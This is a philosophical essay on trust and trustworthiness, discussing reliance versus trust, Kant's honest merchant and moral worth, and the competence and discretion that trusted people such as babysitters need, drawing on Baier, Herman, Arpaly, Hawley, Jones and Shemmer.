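# What makes a person trustworthy: competence, motives and the explanation of one's reasons

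## What is the difference between relying on a person and trusting them?

Trust is an attitude people take towards one another when they leave something they care about partly in someone else's hands, as parents do with a babysitter or patients with a surgeon. Trustworthiness is the property of a person that makes such trust well placed. Philosophers came to the subject late. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" about it in moral philosophy, where she found some discussion of trust in God, governments and contracts but no general account of trust between people. Much of the work since then addresses a question she raised in that paper: what does trusting a person add to relying on them? Many of the answers concern why the trusted person acts as they do. A fairly modest one is that a trustworthy person is competent at the task and acts on motives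 that are at least permissible, meaning that they do not wrong the truster.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Suppose you have a train to catch at six in the morning. You set an alarm clock, and a friend who gets up early agrees to ring you as well. The clock stops in the night, the friend doesn't ring, and you miss the train. You may be annoyed with the clock and wish you had bought a better one. But you have a complaint to raise with your friend, because she said she would ring and you counted on her. Unless she has a decent excuse, she owes you an apology.

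Baier distinguished trust, which "can be betrayed, or at least let down", from mere reliance, which can only end in disappointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses the common example of an alarm clock, which disappoints its owner when it breaks but doesn't betray anyone.

We can rely on people, as we rely on things, without trusting them. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier observed, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells a similar example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague is bad at judging quantities and always brings too much lunch to work, and you eat what she leaves. On the day she gets the quantity right, you go hungry, but you have no complaint against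 her. In a second version, the two of you regularly eat together, she describes what she will bring tomorrow, and you say how much you look forward to it. If she then brings nothing, you might reasonably feel that she has let you down. The lunch and the colleague are the same in both versions, so the difference between reliance and trust must lie in the relationship between the two people.

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, treats vulnerability to betrayal as the test of trust. She admits that ordinary speakers keep the word "betrayal" for matters of some importance, and that she is using it in a somewhat technical sense. She applies the test to small matters too, such as a missed lunch, because even then the disappointment of someone who trusted differs from that of someone who merely relied.

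People often rely on someone and trust them at the same time. Baier imagined a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who can't buy food elsewhere keep shopping there, and they may rely on newly hired guards to frighten off poisoners, though they no longer trust their fellow shoppers. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's love of profit to make him take precautions, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. Baier explained the difference by saying that a person who trusts someone relies on their goodwill. That is one of several rival accounts, and a reader can accept her observation about betrayal without accepting her explanation of it.

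### What reliance is

The usual definition of reliance comes from the philosopher Richard Holton's work on trust in the 1990s. People rely on something happening when they plan on the supposition that it will, even if they aren't certain. A couple who book a garden for their wedding are relying on dry weather even if they think the odds of it are only fair.

If reliance required certainty, people who relied on someone would see no risk in doing so, and it would be hard to understand how trust could be both a form of reliance and a form of accepted risk. Holton's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require certainty. It also shows that someone can rely heavily on a person without trusting them. A confidence trickster builds his whole plan around his victim's generosity, but if she gives him nothing and the plan fails, she hasn't betrayed him.

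Most philosophers therefore think of trust as reliance plus some extra factor. Joshua Kelsall, of the University of Warwick, disagrees. He argues that trust isn't a form of reliance at all, partly because an account built on reliance cannot explain how people come to trust someone again after a betrayal. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a different puzzle, which is that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. A man in a burning house may rely on a rickety ladder because he has no other way down, but it is much less clear that anyone can trust a stranger because it would be convenient. Trust also seems possible before there is any reliance, as when you trust an old friend to keep a secret but have no secret to tell her. It is therefore safer to say only that trust usually includes reliance.

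### Trusting someone to do something

People rarely trust one another in everything. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. For this reason, philosophers mostly write about trust in a three-part form, "A trusts B to do X". Baier preferred "A trusts B with C", where C is some valued thing that B is to take care of.

Baier's variant shows how much judgement the trusted person needs. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way even if he meant well, because nobody entrusted him with the decoration. Small errands call for judgement too. When a reader for the journal objected that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion, Baier replied that the child may find the mailbox sealed. In that case, his parent trusts him to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home.

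Some philosophers doubt that the three-part form is the basic one. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without thinking of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, noting that nobody explains Antony's love of Cleopatra as love of her *for* some particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* also cites Karen Jones's view that three-part analyses miss a "basal" trust that terror often undermines. These objections concern which kind of trust comes first. They don't dispute that adults trust each other in some matters and not in others, and questions about a person's competence and motives nearly always arise over a particular matter.

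### Vulnerability and monitoring

Trusting someone with decisions gives them a chance to do harm. Baier thought the special danger of trust lay in harm the truster has not yet noticed. A plumber, for example, has to decide for himself how to fix the pipes. If he does the work badly, or does more than the house needs, he can pass it off as an honest judgement, keep the customer's trust and do it again. Baier therefore first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability" to another person's ill will, or lack of goodwill, that the truster sees is possible but does not expect.

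The obvious remedy is to watch the plumber. Some watching is harmless, but too much weakens the trust, and nobody has worked out exactly where the limit is. Suppose A trusts B to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows B's car all the way to make sure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that A seems to have stopped trusting B. This is plausibly because A's plans now depend on what A can see, rather than on what B will choose to do when left alone.

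Some precautions leave trust intact. A parent who lets a teenager drive the family car to a summer job may buy extra insurance first. This presumably does little damage to trust because the insurance covers the cost of a crash without restricting the freedom the parent has given the teenager.

### Trusting someone you doubt

The teenager with the car is also the best-known exception to the betrayal test. Parents sometimes lend the car to a son or daughter who they think may well misuse it, hoping the gesture will eventually make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If the car comes back late and dented, these parents will be disappointed, but it would be odd for them to claim betrayal, because they knew this might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as unusual for that reason.

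Hieronymi would say that the parents do not fully trust the child. She distinguishes full-fledged trust, which includes believing that the other person will do the thing, from "entrusting" something to a person despite doubt. In her example, two people agree in the morning to meet for dinner at a restaurant and plan an event. During the day, one of them hears that the other's friends are going to his favourite restaurant to celebrate one friend's surprise promotion, and she begins to doubt that he will come. She goes to meet him anyway. He arrives, and when she tells him about her anxious afternoon, he is more bothered that she doubted him than impressed that she came.

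Victoria McGeer holds nearly the opposite view, that trust is more substantial when it goes beyond the evidence, because the truster's hope can encourage the trusted person to live up to it. The dinner case does seem to show that trust without belief lacks something. But Hieronymi grants that if the man had left his companion stranded several times before, we would readily say that she "decided to trust him", since he could expect no more than that. The word "trust" covers both attitudes, with and without belief. Betrayal is a good test of ordinary trust but a poor test of the trust that parents extend as a form of education.

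### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person trusted, so either can exist without the other. For example, an honest accountant is trustworthy even if everyone suspects him, and many people may trust a charming fraud.

Someone can be right to trust in two senses. Trust is *justified* when it is rational for the truster, for instance because she has good evidence. It is *well-grounded* when the person she trusts is trustworthy. Suppose an employer hires a bookkeeper after reading twenty years of clean audits and phoning three former managers, who all praise him, but he has been stealing the whole time and hiding it expertly. The employer's trust is justified but not well-grounded. If a traveller hands his bag to the first stranger on the platform because he likes her face, and she happens to be scrupulously honest,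 his trust is well-grounded but not justified.

Luck can also protect someone whose trust is misplaced. If the bookkeeper falls ill before he can take anything from his new employer, she loses no money, but her trust is no better grounded than before, because its grounding depends on what he is like. She can improve only her evidence about him, and evidence tends to miss the disguised ill will that worried Baier.

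Almost everyone accepts that a trusted person must be competent to do what the truster trusts them to do, and willing to do it. Someone trusted with a friend's car, for example, must be able to drive and must intend to return it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as relatively uncontroversial that trust requires relying on the other person's competence and willingness.

Writers disagree about whether trust has a third condition, concerning why the person is willing. Some think that any reason is enough as long as it lasts, and that to trust someone is to judge that relying on them carries little risk. Their critics reply that this leaves no difference between trust and reliance. They look for the difference in the trusted person's motives, in what that person has undertaken to do, or in what the truster is entitled to expect. Kant's merchant, who treats his customers honestly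 because honesty is good for trade, is a test case for all these views.

### Reasons for acting

To say precisely why a person is willing, one has to separate two senses of "reason". A justifying reason, which philosophers more often call a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts for it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person acts, and it may be false. Othello, for example, kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened.

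The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction between justifying and motivating reasons with a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a justifying reason for it. If the Chancellor introduces the tax because it will reduce child obesity, that is also her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's company, which makes low-sugar drinks. The justifying reason still applies, and the tax may help children just as much, but she didn't act for that reason. A Chancellor could also notice both advantages and act for both or only one.

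Any of these Chancellors could truthfully tell an interviewer that the tax will reduce child obesity. As an explanation of why she introduced it, that reply would be accurate from the honest Chancellor, incomplete from the one who acted for both reasons, and false from the corrupt one. Parents who had trusted the corrupt Chancellor with their children's health would have got the policy they wanted, but many would still feel betrayed when they read about the company.

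## What does Kant's honest merchant show about motives?

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, including children and customers too inexperienced to notice if they were overcharged. Kant thought a merchant has a duty to deal this way. But he didn't think the fair price proved that the merchant acted from duty, because in a busy market charging it was also to the merchant's advantage.

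### Three motives for one price

A merchant might keep the fixed price because he believes he owes honesty to everyone. He might keep it because he is fond of his customers and wouldn't want to favour one over another. Kant called this kind of motive "immediate inclination", meaning that a person wants to do the thing without a further purpose. Or the merchant might keep it because a good reputation brings in trade. As with the Chancellor's tax on sugary drinks, the justifying reason is the same in every case and only the motivating reason differs.

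Kant saw no reason to think that the merchant loved his customers, and concluded that he acted from self-interest alone. The apparent lack of love doesn't prove this, and neither does the price, since a merchant who acted from duty would charge the same. Kant could draw his conclusion because he had already described the merchant as prudent. Real customers have to infer a merchant's motives from his conduct, which is much harder, and Kant doubted that people could be sure even of their own motives.

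Kant regarded the merchant as an easy case, because acting from duty is easy to distinguish from acting out of self-interest. It is much harder to distinguish from acting on an immediate inclination, as when a man helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Kant wrote that such help deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". He then imagined that grief had destroyed the man's sympathy, but that the man still made himself help people because it was his duty. Only then, according to Kant, does his help have real moral worth.

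Many readers find this hard to accept because it seems to rank a grudging helper above a glad one. The philosopher David Velleman illustrates the problem with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract customers, while the other wants to shortchange them and doesn't only because he believes he mustn't. On Kant's view, only the reluctant shopkeeper's act has moral worth.

### Moral worth and trust

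In these passages Kant is discussing moral worth, not trust. In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly defines the moral worth of an act as the extent to which the person deserves praise or blame for doing it. She points out that Kant never denied that the merchant, whom she calls a grocer, does the right thing. Two people may give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant advised it. The gifts do equal good, but only the compassionate giver deserves much praise.

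Someone who asks about moral worth is usually judging a past act, but a customer deciding whether to trust a merchant wants to know what he will do next, including when she can't check. A merchant might deserve no praise for his fair prices and still be safe to buy from. Anyone who uses Kant's merchant to make a point about trust therefore needs a further step in the argument.

In the preface to the Groundwork, Kant wrote that when people do right for some non-moral reason, their conformity with the moral law is "contingent and precarious", because the same reason will at other times lead them to do wrong. He later considered a man in difficulties who is tempted to make a promise he won't keep. The man may decide against it out of prudence, since losing other people's trust could hurt him more than his present trouble. But Kant thought that being truthful from duty was entirely different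 from being truthful out of worry about the consequences, because departing from duty is certainly wrong, while departing from a policy of prudence can sometimes be very advantageous, even if the policy is safer.

### When a prudent merchant cheats

Suppose the merchant can gain 2 pence by overcharging a customer, but will lose trade worth 100 pence if the customer finds out and tells others. If he is honest only out of prudence, caring only about profit, he will be honest only when the chance of discovery is greater than 2%, because only then is his expected loss greater than his gain.

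| Customer | Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Gain from overcharging | What the prudent merchant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regular | 0.5 | 50 | 2 | Charges the fair price |
| A child | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | Charges the fair price |
| A traveller who will never return | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | Overcharges |

The child is less able than the regular to spot a bad price, but her parents may check her change when she gets home. The merchant cheats the traveller, who has nobody to check for him but has as good a claim to a fair price as the other two.

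The merchant's honesty towards the child also depends on the numbers, so it can change while his character stays the same. Suppose he is about to sell the shop and move away, so that a bad reputation would cost him only 15. His expected loss from overcharging the child falls to 1.5, and he now cheats her, though he still charges the regular a fair price because the expected loss there is 7.5. Or suppose a bad reputation would cost him 100 again, but the child wants to buy something expensive, on which he could make an extra 12 by overcharging her. His expected loss is only 10, so he cheats her in this case too.

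Kant's merchant has a single price for everyone, so he may not calculate afresh for each customer. He may have written the price on a board, or decided that honesty is less trouble as a habit, which is roughly the policy Kant imagined a prudent promiser adopting. But a prudent man will compare policies just as he compares sales. If fifty travellers pass through in a summer, overcharging only travellers brings in 100 and costs him, on average, no more than 50. He will keep to his single price only if something else, such as the board, makes the exception expensive.

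A merchant who is honest on principle doesn't make this calculation. He may know that the traveller has one chance in a hundred of noticing an overcharge, but that doesn't affect his price. This difference in motive matters more to the traveller than to anyone else in the shop, because the traveller can't watch the merchant and won't be back. An overcharge he never discovers is the kind of hidden harm that worried Baier.

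### Herman on doing right by accident

*On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), by Barbara Herman, gives the best-known modern account of why Kant thought so little of the prudent merchant's motive. Herman argues that when someone does the right thing out of self-interest or sympathy, the act is right by accident, even though the person did it on purpose. Someone who acts from duty cares about whether the act is right, so its rightness is, in a phrase that Arpaly quotes, "the non-accidental effect of the agent's concern".

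What Herman calls an accident can happen often. In a passage quoted in Samuel Kahn's *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*, she allows that non-moral motives may lead to dutiful acts as regularly as one likes, but she objects that the regularity depends on "a fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances". The prudent merchant may charge his regulars fairly every day for thirty years, but he does so because his interests happen to coincide with theirs. When they don't, as with the traveller, he doesn't charge fairly.

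Herman makes the same complaint about sympathy. Someone who sees a stranger struggling to carry a painting outside a museum might hurry over to help. The helper does a good deed if the stranger is an artist but assists in a burglary if the stranger is a thief, and his wish to be useful is equally strong in both cases.

A merchant can satisfy Herman's condition and still care about money. As Kahn explains, she holds that other motives may be present as long as they aren't the grounds on which the person chooses, and that duty can also act as a background limit on what people do for other reasons. A merchant might choose his street, his stock and his opening hours purely for profit. He is still honest on principle if he won't consider overcharging the traveller to make money.

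Herman's explanation of moral worth is easy to extend to trust, because it already concerns how people with a given motive act. In *The Motive of Duty and Kantian Moral Worth*, Kahn instead argues that acting from duty has special worth because it is an instance of good willing, and only the good will is good without conditions. On this view, the motive's worth doesn't come from its reliability. Kant himself wrote that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing. But a customer who wants the right change needs more than the merchant's good will, so the argument about trust has to rest on how the motive affects the merchant's conduct, whichever account of its worth is correct.

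### Can someone do wrong from duty?

If Herman is right, nobody who acts from duty can be acting against it. Kahn objects that this makes the motive of duty infallible. He considers a defence suggested by John Hardwig, who thinks Kant may have held that people can't be mistaken about what their duty is. On that assumption, if a merchant gives correct change because he believes it is his duty, then it is his duty, and his motive cannot have led him to act against duty. Kahn doesn't attribute this assumption to Herman, but he thinks her condition needs either it or a substitute.

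Kahn also thinks Kant rejected it. In a later book, *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that people can sometimes err when they judge whether something is a duty. Some of the evidence on Herman's side comes from the same page of the *Groundwork* as the merchant, where Kant leaves out acts "already recognized as contrary to duty" because nobody could do them from duty. Kahn replies that this applies only when the person acting recognises that the act is contrary to duty, so someone who sincerely mistakes a wrong for a duty may well do it from duty.

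Herman's example of the art thief is open to the same objection. As Jessica Isserow reports in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (2019), Thomas Hurka noticed that a dutiful passer-by might help the thief too, if she wrongly believed that the duty to help others outranks any duty to respect property. Paulina Sliwa's solution is that an act has moral worth only if the person doing it wants to do what is right and knows that the act is right.

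Isserow thinks Sliwa's condition is too strict. In her example, John sees a child drowning. He isn't sure that he is morally required to save her, because he thinks he may have conflicting duties to himself, but his reasons for believing he is are slightly better than his reasons for believing he isn't. He jumps in and rescues her. Under Sliwa's condition, John deserves no credit for the rescue because he didn't know that he was doing the right thing, but most of us would praise him.

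### Responding to what makes the act right

Arpaly rejects Herman's condition in a different way. She asks us to imagine a world where an invisible hand ensures that pursuing profit always leads to right acts. The merchant's motive would then be completely dependable, but Arpaly thinks we would still feel that he does right by accident. She compares him to a person who reads *Lolita* because he loves scandal, and so happens to read a great novel. The merchant's reason for charging a fair price has nothing to do with what makes it right, just as the reader's reason for picking up the book has nothing to do with what makes it good.

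On Arpaly's view, people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits holds much the same view, which *From duty for the right reasons* calls the "Right Reasons View". On this view, people can deserve praise without having thought about duty. Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that he is helping to steal someone's property and that a better boy would turn Jim in. But after days on a raft with Jim, he has come to see him as a person like himself, and on Arpaly's reading that is why he can't turn him in. He acts well for a good reason while believing that he is acting badly. A merchant could be like this in a small way if he charged a child fairly because she couldn't tell if he cheated her, without thinking about his duties.

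The view also explains why a sense of duty isn't enough. Arpaly describes an extremist called Ron, who believes that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill a Jewish woman named Tamara, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Refraining is right, but Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong. For a milder case, suppose a merchant thinks he owes honesty only to members of his own church. He charges a fellow member the right price, entirely from duty, then cheats the next customer, who isn't a member, with a clear conscience.

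The usual objection to Arpaly and Markovits is that the right reasons can lead to the wrong acts. Sliwa imagines a woman called Jean who gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to spare her great embarrassment. That is a good reason to offer a lift, but the same motive might have led Jean to kill her friend's ex-boyfriend if that had been the only way to prevent the embarrassment. Isserow replies that very few people's wish to help is so indiscriminate, and that giving a friend a lift doesn't show that Jean would do just anything for her. She accepts that Jean's motive, as described, doesn't rule this out.

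Isserow doesn't think praise requires a guarantee. She proposes that a right act is no accident, in the sense relevant to praise, if the person does it competently and out of a morally relevant concern. The concern can be either to do right or for what makes the act right. Competence here means having justified beliefs about what one is doing. Cara, who has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief and gives because a coin she tossed landed tails, isn't competent in this sense. The prudent merchant fails Isserow's test because his concern is profit, which has nothing to do with why the price is fair. Velleman's reluctant shopkeeper passes it if his belief that he mustn't cheat is justified, and so does a merchant who cares that a child shouldn't pay too much.

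Isserow's condition concerns only a person's actual motives. Suppose you rescue your poodle from a river, and a bystander says that you wouldn't have jumped in if nobody had been watching. Isserow agrees that this would count against you, but only as evidence that you were after applause. What you would have done in a different situation doesn't in itself affect the credit you deserve for this rescue. One reason she gives is that children, and people with bad records who are trying to do better, should be able to earn praise. She acknowledges that her condition offers no assurance about how a person would act in other circumstances.

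That seems right to me about moral worth, given how people praise one another, and it is also why moral worth is a poor substitute for trustworthiness.

A man who deserves full credit for charging fairly today might still overcharge tomorrow if the sum were larger or his mood were worse. This matters to the traveller about to hand over his purse, who may be dealing with the man in one of those circumstances.

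### Duty, sympathy and inspection

If trust depends on how people would act in a range of circumstances, then duty has weaknesses too, because the principled merchant may be wrong about what he owes. He might sincerely believe, for instance, that travellers should pay more because they don't contribute to the town's upkeep. Kahn notes that for Kant nothing more can be asked of a person who has followed his conscience, so this merchant may be free of guilt even though the traveller pays too much. But a merchant who thinks the higher price is fair has no need to hide it, so the traveller, unlike the prudent merchant's victims, can see it and argue with him or go elsewhere.

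A sense of duty can also be weak. Arpaly describes people who act for moral reasons but give up as soon as they have serious troubles of their own, and a woman who donates to charity on a whim because her credit card is within reach of the bed. She measures the depth of a person's concern partly by how much it takes to stop them acting on it. This applies equally to concern for duty and concern for other people, and anyone who relies on such a concern has good reason to want it to be hard to override.

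Sympathy is contingent, as Kant said. A merchant who charges fairly out of fondness may be less careful with a customer he finds rude, and he may charge a child he is fond of less than everyone else. But his fondness for the child doesn't depend on whether her parents check her change. In this respect he is more like the principled merchant than the prudent one, a resemblance obscured by Kant's division between duty and all other motives.

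Institutions raise a more serious difficulty, because they can make prudence very dependable. Suppose the town appoints an inspector to check a sample of receipts, and the chance that either he or the traveller discovers the fraud rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The merchant's expected loss is now 5, so he charges the traveller fairly. A fine would also work. If the chance stays at 0.01 but the merchant would pay a fine of 200 on top of his lost trade, his expected loss is 3, still more than the 2 he would gain. With enough inspectors and fines, the prudent merchant may treat his customers better than a principled merchant with odd ideas about travellers. Kant's claim in the preface that non-moral motives lead to wrong acts more often than right ones looks much too strong for such a town.

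So a merchant can be reliable without acting from duty. His motive matters more as his discretion grows, because it becomes harder for any institution to make honesty profitable every time. Inspectors can check prices and weights, but they are much less useful when a customer asks which of two remedies she should buy and the more expensive one is no better. Her position is then like that of Baier's customer with the plumber.

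The prudent merchant's customers are also relying on the inspector, whether they know it or not. They may be right to do so, and whether prudence is a permissible motive for treating people fairly is a separate question. But if the traveller hears that the inspector is away for the week, he has a reason to avoid the prudent merchant's shop, though not the shop of a merchant who would have charged him the fair price anyway.

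## What must a trustworthy person be able to do?

A merchant with excellent motives may still sell a customer the wrong medicine if he can't tell two remedies apart. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, starts with the thought that trustworthiness requires honesty and good will, but warns against leaving out knowledge, skill and self-control. Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, complains that writers on trust rarely discuss competence and rush on to motives.

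### Skill, and knowing what care requires

Suppose a couple go out for the evening and leave their four-year-old daughter, Ella, with a student called Tom. Ella is allergic to nuts, so her parents show Tom where they keep her adrenaline pen. He needs to be able to cook pasta, get her to bed and use the pen if she has a reaction.

He also needs to know when to use these skills. Banu describes a colleague with long experience and an impressive record whom you would still hesitate to trust, because she never manages to fit her expertise to your project's needs. Tom would be like her if he had practised with the pen on a first-aid course but saw no cause for concern when Ella ate a biscuit and said her mouth felt funny.

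According to Banu, the philosopher Karen Jones argued in 1996 that the competence we expect from someone depends on our relationship with them. We expect technical competence from a professional, a grasp of the norms between strangers from a stranger, and "a kind of moral competence" from a friend. Tom needs some moral competence too. Suppose Ella falls out of bed and bangs her head, cries for a minute, and is soon laughing again. When her parents come home and ask how she was, Tom says she was lovely because he doesn't want to spoil their evening. His answer is true and he means well, but parents need to hear about a bang on the head because the symptoms can take hours to appear. Tom hasn't grasped that being honest with them includes telling them about the fall.

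In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones adds that a trustworthy person must be able to recognise when someone is counting on her, and roughly for what. Some people see expectations everywhere and become meddlesome, while others miss them and fail to do what was expected. Ella's parents never mention photographs, but they are counting on Tom not to post any of her online. They aren't counting on him to reorganise her bookshelf. Jones thinks recognising such expectations takes a lot of background social knowledge, which is why it can be hard to be trustworthy to someone from a very different culture, even for a person who would gladly help if she knew when and how.

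### When the instructions run out

*The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* (Shemmer, 2025) begins with another babysitting example. You agree to look after your friends' baby for two hours, and warn them that you have to catch a train half an hour after that for an important meeting in London. After two hours your friends haven't come back, and you can't reach them. You could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a new neighbour you know slightly, or take her with you.

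Better instructions would not have removed the problem altogether, because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. A woman delivering a parcel may find that the road is blocked, that the family has moved to Dubai, or that a trembling child is alone in the house. A catch-all rule, such as bringing the parcel back if she can't deliver it, doesn't help much. Shemmer imagines that someone attached a time bomb to the parcel while the woman was in a shop, and that she has just enough time to follow the rule and return it to the sender before it explodes.

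Baier saw that trust leaves room for discretion, but according to Shemmer she never gave a standard for using it. He tries out several possible standards.

Shemmer argues that a trusted person isn't free to do as she likes when her task becomes impossible. In Shemmer's example, Limor, who lives in Tokyo, asks her friend Deedee in Jerusalem to buy an expensive bouquet for a man called Samir. On the way to his house, Deedee learns that he has died. She can't return the flowers because the florist has gone out of business, so she throws them away and goes to the cinema. Limor would surely think this untrustworthy, since Deedee could have given the flowers to Samir's children or even kept them.

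A trusted person also shouldn't always complete as much of the task as she can. If your boss sends you to buy four pastries for four guests and the only bakery has three left, it may be better to bring none than to offend the guest who goes without.

Shemmer also rejects the idea that a trustworthy person should do whatever is best for the truster. In his example, Limor is isolating with Covid and asks Deedee to buy her a yogurt with 3% fat, but the shop has only fat-free and 5%. Deedee picks the fat-free one because it is healthier, though she knows Limor won't like it. Shemmer thinks this is untrustworthy even if Deedee is right about Limor's health. Babysitters are not an exception, even though they should do what is best for the child, because the trusters are the parents, who want somebody to look after the child's interests. Shemmer makes the same point about carers and legal trustees.

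His case against using morality as the standard is more contentious. In *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone asks Al Neri to kill Don Barzini. Suppose a police car turns up and Neri can't go through with it. Morally, he ought to tell the police about the plan, but that would hardly be a trustworthy way to treat Corleone. This argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that a person can be trustworthy in carrying out a murder. Shemmer has another argument that doesn't rely on a criminal example. Morality may permit several ways of dealing with the baby and the train, and the parents' preferences should then influence which one the babysitter chooses.

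Shemmer's own standard, which he qualifies in two ways, is that the trusted person should do what the truster would have wanted her to do to achieve the truster's aim, if the truster had thought about the situation.

The first limits how much a truster can expect. Suppose Deedee agrees to take a parcel 3 miles and then finds that the address is 40 miles away. If she would have refused a 40-mile errand at the start, she can refuse now without being any less trustworthy. Her refusal has to make sense given her own concerns, and it can't come from a prejudice against the truster. If what the truster would have wanted is too much for her, she should choose the option the truster would have liked best from those that aren't too much.

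The other qualification concerns trusters who want something foolish. Dora, already drunk, gives Frieda her car keys to keep during a party and promises to stop drinking, but by the end she is drunker and wants them back. It seems that Frieda should do what a wiser Dora would want. But if trusted people always did that, someone who had agreed to post a friend's application to a philosophy department might shred it, reasoning that a wiser friend would choose another career. Shemmer's solution is to ask how far the truster, when she handed over the task, would have wanted the other person to follow her wiser self. Dora would probably have wanted this where her life was at stake. The applicant might have welcomed it in choosing a postbox, but not in choosing a career.

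By this standard, the babysitter should ask what his friends would choose. If they hardly know the neighbour, they would probably want him to miss his meeting. He might answer that he would never have agreed to babysit on those terms. But then his friends would have found someone else. Shemmer accepts that this puts more pressure on him to stay, though he doesn't think it requires him to.

The babysitter can't be certain what his friends would say, and Shemmer thinks discretion comes from this uncertainty. There is a right answer, but reasonable people can disagree about what it is, so a truster should be charitable about honest mistakes. Shemmer adds that friends tend to be better people to trust because they know each other's preferences. If so, knowing the truster is part of being competent. An agency nanny may know far more about babies than an old family friend, but still be worse at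 guessing whether the parents would want her to call on the neighbour.

### Promising too much

Suppose Tom's evening with Ella goes well and other families start ringing him. He likes children and hates to disappoint anyone, so he says yes to all of them. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley (2019) argues that people like this can become untrustworthy however well they mean. For her, trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, and people can fail at this by taking on too many commitments, or ones that are too hard for them. Lewendon-Evans, in a review also titled *How To Be Trustworthy*, explains that on Hawley's view a good promisor makes the right promises as well as keeping them.

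If Tom makes five promises for next month and has a 90% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others, his chance of keeping all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If he did this every month, he would let somebody down in about five months of a typical year, even though each promise looked sensible when he made it. His real chance is probably lower, because he has to keep all five promises in the same few evenings.

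In the chapter *Obstacles to Being Trustworthy*, Hawley lists what a person needs to be trustworthy. Tom needs to know what he is competent to do and to have some control over which commitments he takes on. He also needs to know what he has already committed himself to, which can be hard. If he tells a family that he'll "probably be around" on Saturday, they may take that as a commitment and book a restaurant. He also needs enough control over his own actions to do what he said he would.

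So when a sixth family rings, the trustworthy thing may be to say no. Hawley admits that refusing new commitments can be ungenerous and has real drawbacks for oneself and others. Her account allows someone to be trustworthy while avoiding commitments as far as possible. But in the chapter *Trustworthiness* she points out that friendship and work usually commit us to taking on further commitments. A close friend of Ella's parents who refused every request for help might be breaking a commitment of this kind, even if she had never promised to babysit.

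Refusing is also easier for some people than for others. If Tom has a second job and his manager changes the rota at a day's notice, he will miss more evenings than a student with richer parents, even if he is just as skilled and cares just as much. Hawley counts poverty, poor health, social exclusion and imbalances of power among the obstacles to being trustworthy. She notes that other people can't always see these obstacles, so the families may conclude that Tom is careless.

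### Letting people know what they can count on

A person can be competent and willing to help without anyone knowing it. Jones calls a person basically trustworthy towards someone in some area if she is competent in that area and would treat the other person's counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Rich trustworthiness adds the ability to signal this reliably, so that others know what they can count on her for. Saying "Trust me!" usually isn't enough, since someone who doesn't already trust you has little reason to be persuaded by it. Jones wants people to show their trustworthiness by doing something that anticipates what others will need. For example, Tom might ask Ella's parents before they leave whether they have a practice pen he can try.

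Tom also has to know what the parents will treat as a signal, because he sends some signals without meaning to. If he mentions that he studies medicine, they may assume that he could cope with any emergency. If he is in his first term and has so far learned mostly biochemistry, he ought to correct them. To do so, he has to know the limits of his own competence, and Jones thinks people need help with this from frank friends and from institutions such as certification boards. She doesn't want people to hide their abilities either. But when people don't trust someone capable because of a stereotype, as when parents won't consider a male babysitter, she blames those who withhold their trust and calls it a form of disrespect.

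A richly trustworthy person can also tell people when they shouldn't count on her, which is better than ignoring trust she doesn't want. If Tom tells a family that he can manage a four-year-old but has never looked after a newborn, he avoids a commitment he might not be able to meet, and they still have time to find someone who can.

### Ability in management research

Researchers who study trust in organisations often use a 1995 model by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. Cohen (2023) explains in *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust* that they see trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions because one expects that person to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. They divide the grounds for this expectation into ability, benevolence (wishing the truster well) and integrity (holding to sound principles). Banu reports that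 they understand ability as the skills and attributes that give someone influence in a particular domain, including skills such as communication as well as technical ones.

Tom's skill with the adrenaline pen clearly belongs under ability. His silence about Ella's fall is harder to classify. It might count as poor communication, and so as a lack of ability, but a manager filling in a questionnaire could just as easily give him a low score for integrity. Saying yes to too many families is hard to classify for the same reason. The model also concerns what the truster believes about the trusted person, so a skilled impostor could score well on all three counts.

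### Can competence and motive come apart?

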